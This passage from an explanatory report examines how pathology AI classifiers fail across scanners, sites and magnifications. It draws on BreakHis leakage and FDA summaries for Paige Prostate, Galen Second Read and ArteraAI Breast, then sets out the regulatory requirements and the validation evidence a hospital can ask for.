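Most of that evidence is about ranking, and a constant shift in scores doesn't affect ranking within a hospital. In the same audit, however, the liver network's yes-or-no decisions about cirrhosis on new scanners, made at the default cutoff, were no more accurate than calling every patient free of it. Removing the scanner signal might not have helped, because cirrhosis was also more common among patients imaged on some scanners than on others, which by itself changes the best cutoff.

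The two-number example is consistent with both the lymph node and Granada results, although they look contradictory. The damage depends on how far the new hospital shifts the scores relative to the distance between the diagnoses. A metastasis looks very different from normal lymph node, so a shift can leave most of the ranking intact. Benign breast changes and atypical hyperplasia look much more alike, and in Granada the benign slides moved towards the lesions by 0.41 to 0.97 standard deviations, enough to push nearly all of them over the cutoff. The same classifiers still ranked malignant slides above the rest about as well as before.

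## What the findings mean for clinical use

A good patient-wise score on BreakHis shows that a classifier can tell benign from malignant fields in new patients of one Brazilian laboratory, photographed with the same microscope and camera. This is enough to decide whether a method deserves further work, but it is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a hospital's scanned slides.

A scanned slide contains far more tissue than the fields selected for BreakHis. A section with a 15 mm square of tissue has the area of about 2,900 BreakHis images at 40×. If the slide were entirely benign, a classifier that correctly classifies 95% of benign fields would still call about 145 of them malignant. The share of malignant calls that are correct also depends on how many of the cases are malignant. For a classifier that detects 95% of malignant cases and correctly classifies 80% of benign ones,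 that share is 91% when 68.6% of cases are malignant, as in BreakHis, but 61% in a clinic where 25% are malignant.

### How each failure would reach a patient

If a hospital replaces its scanner but keeps its software and cutoff, and the new scanner lowers every malignancy score, some cancers drop below the cutoff without any change in AUC. The error can be hard to notice. For example, Galen Second Read checks prostate biopsies that a pathologist has already called benign. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025), it gives no further output for a slide that it doesn't flag, so the benign diagnosis would stand. A scanner that raises the scores produces false alarms instead, as in Granada, where the classifiers flagged nearly every benign slide.

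Benign tissue at an unfamiliar scale also leads to false alarms, as in the BreakHis test with 40× held out. A pathologist can overrule a false alarm, but doesn't always. In a study of Galen Second Read, 12 pathologists at four sites read 772 slides with and without the software. With it, their sensitivity rose from 90.5% to 93.9%, but their specificity fell from 91.1% to 87.9%. One pathologist's specificity fell by almost 12 points. A false alarm can lead to extra stains and a delay, or to treatment for a cancer the patient doesn't have.

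False alarms also add up over a patient's slides. In another study of the same product, specificity was 91.6% per slide but 46.9% per patient, because one flagged slide is enough to flag the patient.

Data leakage in a benchmark can mislead a hospital when it chooses a product. A buyer who relied on the BreakHis network's image-wise score of 99.4% would expect 6 errors per 1,000 images but get about 76 on images from new patients. The buyer might also decide that the software needs less checking.

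### What US authorisations name

The FDA authorises pathology software for use with particular equipment. *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026), a survey by the consultancy Innolitics, counts seven authorised algorithms that analyse whole-slide images up to April 2026. The table shows two of them and a breast product authorised in May.

| Product | Task | Named scanner and image |
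|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate (2021) | Mark the spot most suspicious for cancer | Philips Ultra Fast |
| Galen Second Read (2025) | Flag biopsies first read as benign | Philips Ultra Fast, iSyntax files; tested at 40× |
| ArteraAI Breast (2026) | Estimate the risk of distant spread | Philips Ultra Fast, iSyntax, 40×, 0.25 µm per pixel; or Leica Aperio GT450 DX, SVS, 40×, 0.26 µm per pixel |

A photograph from a microscope camera is not a valid input for any of the three, so a laboratory without a slide scanner can't use them. Such laboratories might find a BreakHis classifier most attractive.

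The FDA's decision summary for Paige Prostate, reproduced in Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, has the most useful comparison between laboratories. The company trained the software on 33,543 slides from one US site, scanned on a Leica machine, but the FDA authorised it for the Philips scanner. The accuracy study used a single Philips scanner on 728 slides from that site and 217 others, so scanner differences can't explain the gap in accuracy between the two groups.

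Sensitivity was about the same for slides from the original site (94.1%) and from elsewhere (94.9%). Specificity was 96.7% for the original site and 91.9% for the others, so benign slides from elsewhere set off false alarms about two and a half times as often, although the confidence intervals for specificity overlap slightly. According to the summary, the false alarms were due to pen marks, blur from uneven tissue thickness and other artefacts. The summary also notes that the patients from elsewhere were more varied.

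The scanner comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear. For Galen Second Read, the company scanned the same slides on three scanners of the same Philips model, and the software correctly classified 33, 33 and 32 of the 38 negative slides. In Stockholm, the large shifts appeared between different scanner models. The Galen test supports using the software on other scanners of the same Philips model, which is what the authorisation allows.

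### A breast product at three laboratories

The FDA cleared ArteraAI Breast on 4 May 2026 for early breast cancers that are hormone receptor-positive and HER2-negative. Its maker, Artera (2026), calls it the first and only FDA-cleared breast cancer risk tool based on digital slides. It combines features of the slide with the patient's age, tumour size and lymph node status to place the patient in a low-risk or high-risk group. It is used only after a pathologist has diagnosed cancer, so it doesn't tell benign from malignant tissue.

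The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a retrospective study of 1,271 patients from three US sites, diagnosed between 2006 and 2019. The cancer had spread to distant organs within five years in an estimated 0.9% of the low-risk group and 8.7% of the high-risk group, and within ten years in 2.8% and 16.6%. Overall, the score separated the patients well.

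The summary doesn't break the results down by site or scanner. One site supplied 1,031 of the patients and another only 54. At the average rate, about two of those 54 would have had distant spread within five years, so the study is mostly evidence about one hospital. The summary does give results by race. In the high-risk group, the ten-year risk was 20.1% for White patients and 6.4% for African American patients, but the second figure is based on four cases of spread among 63 patients.

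In a separate test of the scanners, three laboratories scanned samples from 50 patients on both scanner models on five different days, making 15 scans per sample on each model. The software put 45 of the 50 samples in the same group every time. The boundary between the groups is a score of 30. The table shows the other five samples.

| Sample | Average score, Philips | Scans rated high-risk, Philips | Average score, Leica | Scans rated high-risk, Leica |
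|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30.4 | 47% | 33.6 | 100% |
| 26 | 31.6 | 87% | 28.3 | 0% |
| 27 | 33.3 | 93% | 29.3 | 0% |
| 28 | 36.1 | 100% | 31.4 | 80% |
| 30 | 39.7 | 100% | 31.0 | 60% |

The FDA lists the samples separately for each scanner, so the table relies on the numbering being the same in both lists. This is very likely, because the scores match closely. If so, the usual risk group for samples 25, 26 and 27 differed between scanners. Results also varied by laboratory. On the Philips scanners, sample 25 was always low-risk at one laboratory and always high-risk at another.

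Averaged over all 50 samples, scores were about 1.4 points lower on the Leica. The FDA's analysis assesses each scanner separately and doesn't report this difference. It is small compared with the range of scores, but many patients are close to the high-risk boundary. In the clinical study, 364 of the 1,271 patients scored between 25 and 30. If their scores were evenly spread, a one-point rise would move about 73 patients, or 6%, into the high-risk group, which may affect the treatment they are offered after surgery.

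The authorisation includes a predetermined change control plan, which lets the company add other FDA-cleared scanners and file formats after tests like those for the Philips scanner. A hospital that buys an unlisted scanner must wait until the company adds it. The plan doesn't cover a change of stain or section thickness. The FDA published final, nonbinding guidance on such plans in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

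### What the rules ask about data and monitoring

The eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology* sets out binding US requirements for Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read. (ArteraAI Breast falls under a neighbouring regulation.) The training data must cover the conditions the software is likely to meet, such as different fixation times, slide processing methods, sites and patients. The company must measure how much results vary between operators, scanners and sites. The labelling must describe situations in which the software may fail, and must summarise results by relevant confounders, including scanning equipment, "as applicable".

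Nothing in this list requires testing whether the software relies on the scanner or hospital. A company could meet the scanner requirement by using several machines of one model, as the maker of Galen Second Read did.

The FDA's broader advice on AI devices is less settled. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing them throughout their life, and its device chief has said that a final version is planned, MedTech Dive reports. According to *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA asks developers in the guidance to validate performance across representative populations and to monitor devices in use for drift, a gradual change in performance. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

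In the European Union, software that analyses tissue for diagnosis comes under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, which has applied since May 2022. Manufacturers must demonstrate clinical performance and keep collecting performance data after sale. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Under Article 10, training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and reflect the setting where the system will be used. Article 26 requires hospitals, among other duties, to make sure that the input data they control suit the system's purpose.

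These high-risk duties don't yet apply to medical products. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). It moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The later date applies to diagnostic software. The duties may change before then, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the device rules the main framework for medical AI (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*).

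### The evidence a hospital should ask for

The hospital should ask how many patients and sites were in the test set, how many of the patients had benign tumours, and whether any patient or site also appeared in training. Keeping patients separate between training and testing would have exposed the inflated BreakHis scores, and keeping sites separate would have caught the TCGA classifiers whose predictions failed at unseen hospitals. Results should be listed by site, because most of the cases behind a pooled figure can come from one hospital.

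The hospital needs the sensitivity and specificity for each scanner and scale, at the cutoff the product uses, and the share of patients whose result differs between scanners. AUC alone isn't enough, as the Stockholm scans showed. Results by scale would have revealed the false alarms on benign BreakHis images at 40× and 200×. Scale should be given in microns per pixel, which guards against mistakes like the one on the kaiko.ai page.

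Before using the software on patients, the hospital can test it on archived slides with known diagnoses. Detecting a severe failure takes few slides. The Granada classifiers had a specificity of about 0.5 on their original slides, so they should have cleared about five of ten benign slides. At that rate, the chance of clearing one or none is about 1%, so ten benign slides would probably have been enough to reveal the problem. Estimating specificity precisely takes more slides. With 100 benign slides, a specificity of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The hospital also has to be willing to reject the software, since changing the cutoff didn't fix the classifiers in Granada.

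When a laboratory replaces its scanner, it can repeat its checks by scanning a fixed set of glass slides on both machines before removing the old one. If scores vary between scanners as they did for ArteraAI Breast, 30 slides would measure the average shift to within about 0.7 points, enough to detect the 1.4-point difference. The set should include slides from patients with scores near the cutoff, because their results are the ones that change. This check would have caught the scanner shifts in Stockholm. Checking a new stain requires fresh sections from stored tissue blocks, because the old slides still carry the old dye.

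Scanning one slide on two machines directly tests whether a classifier relies on the scanner. To test reliance on the hospital, the developer can repeat the lymph node experiment with planted links. This would have caught the shortcut behind the mislabelled malignant patch that HealthCapital describes. A probe score cannot replace these tests, because HistoEncoder had both the highest slide recovery and the highest accuracy on the prostate benchmark.

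The researchers at the University of Warwick also want developers to test their models within patient subgroups and compare them with simple clinical baselines. The FDA's summary for ArteraAI Breast has no such baseline, so a hospital can't tell from it how much the slide image adds to a prediction based on age, tumour size and lymph nodes.
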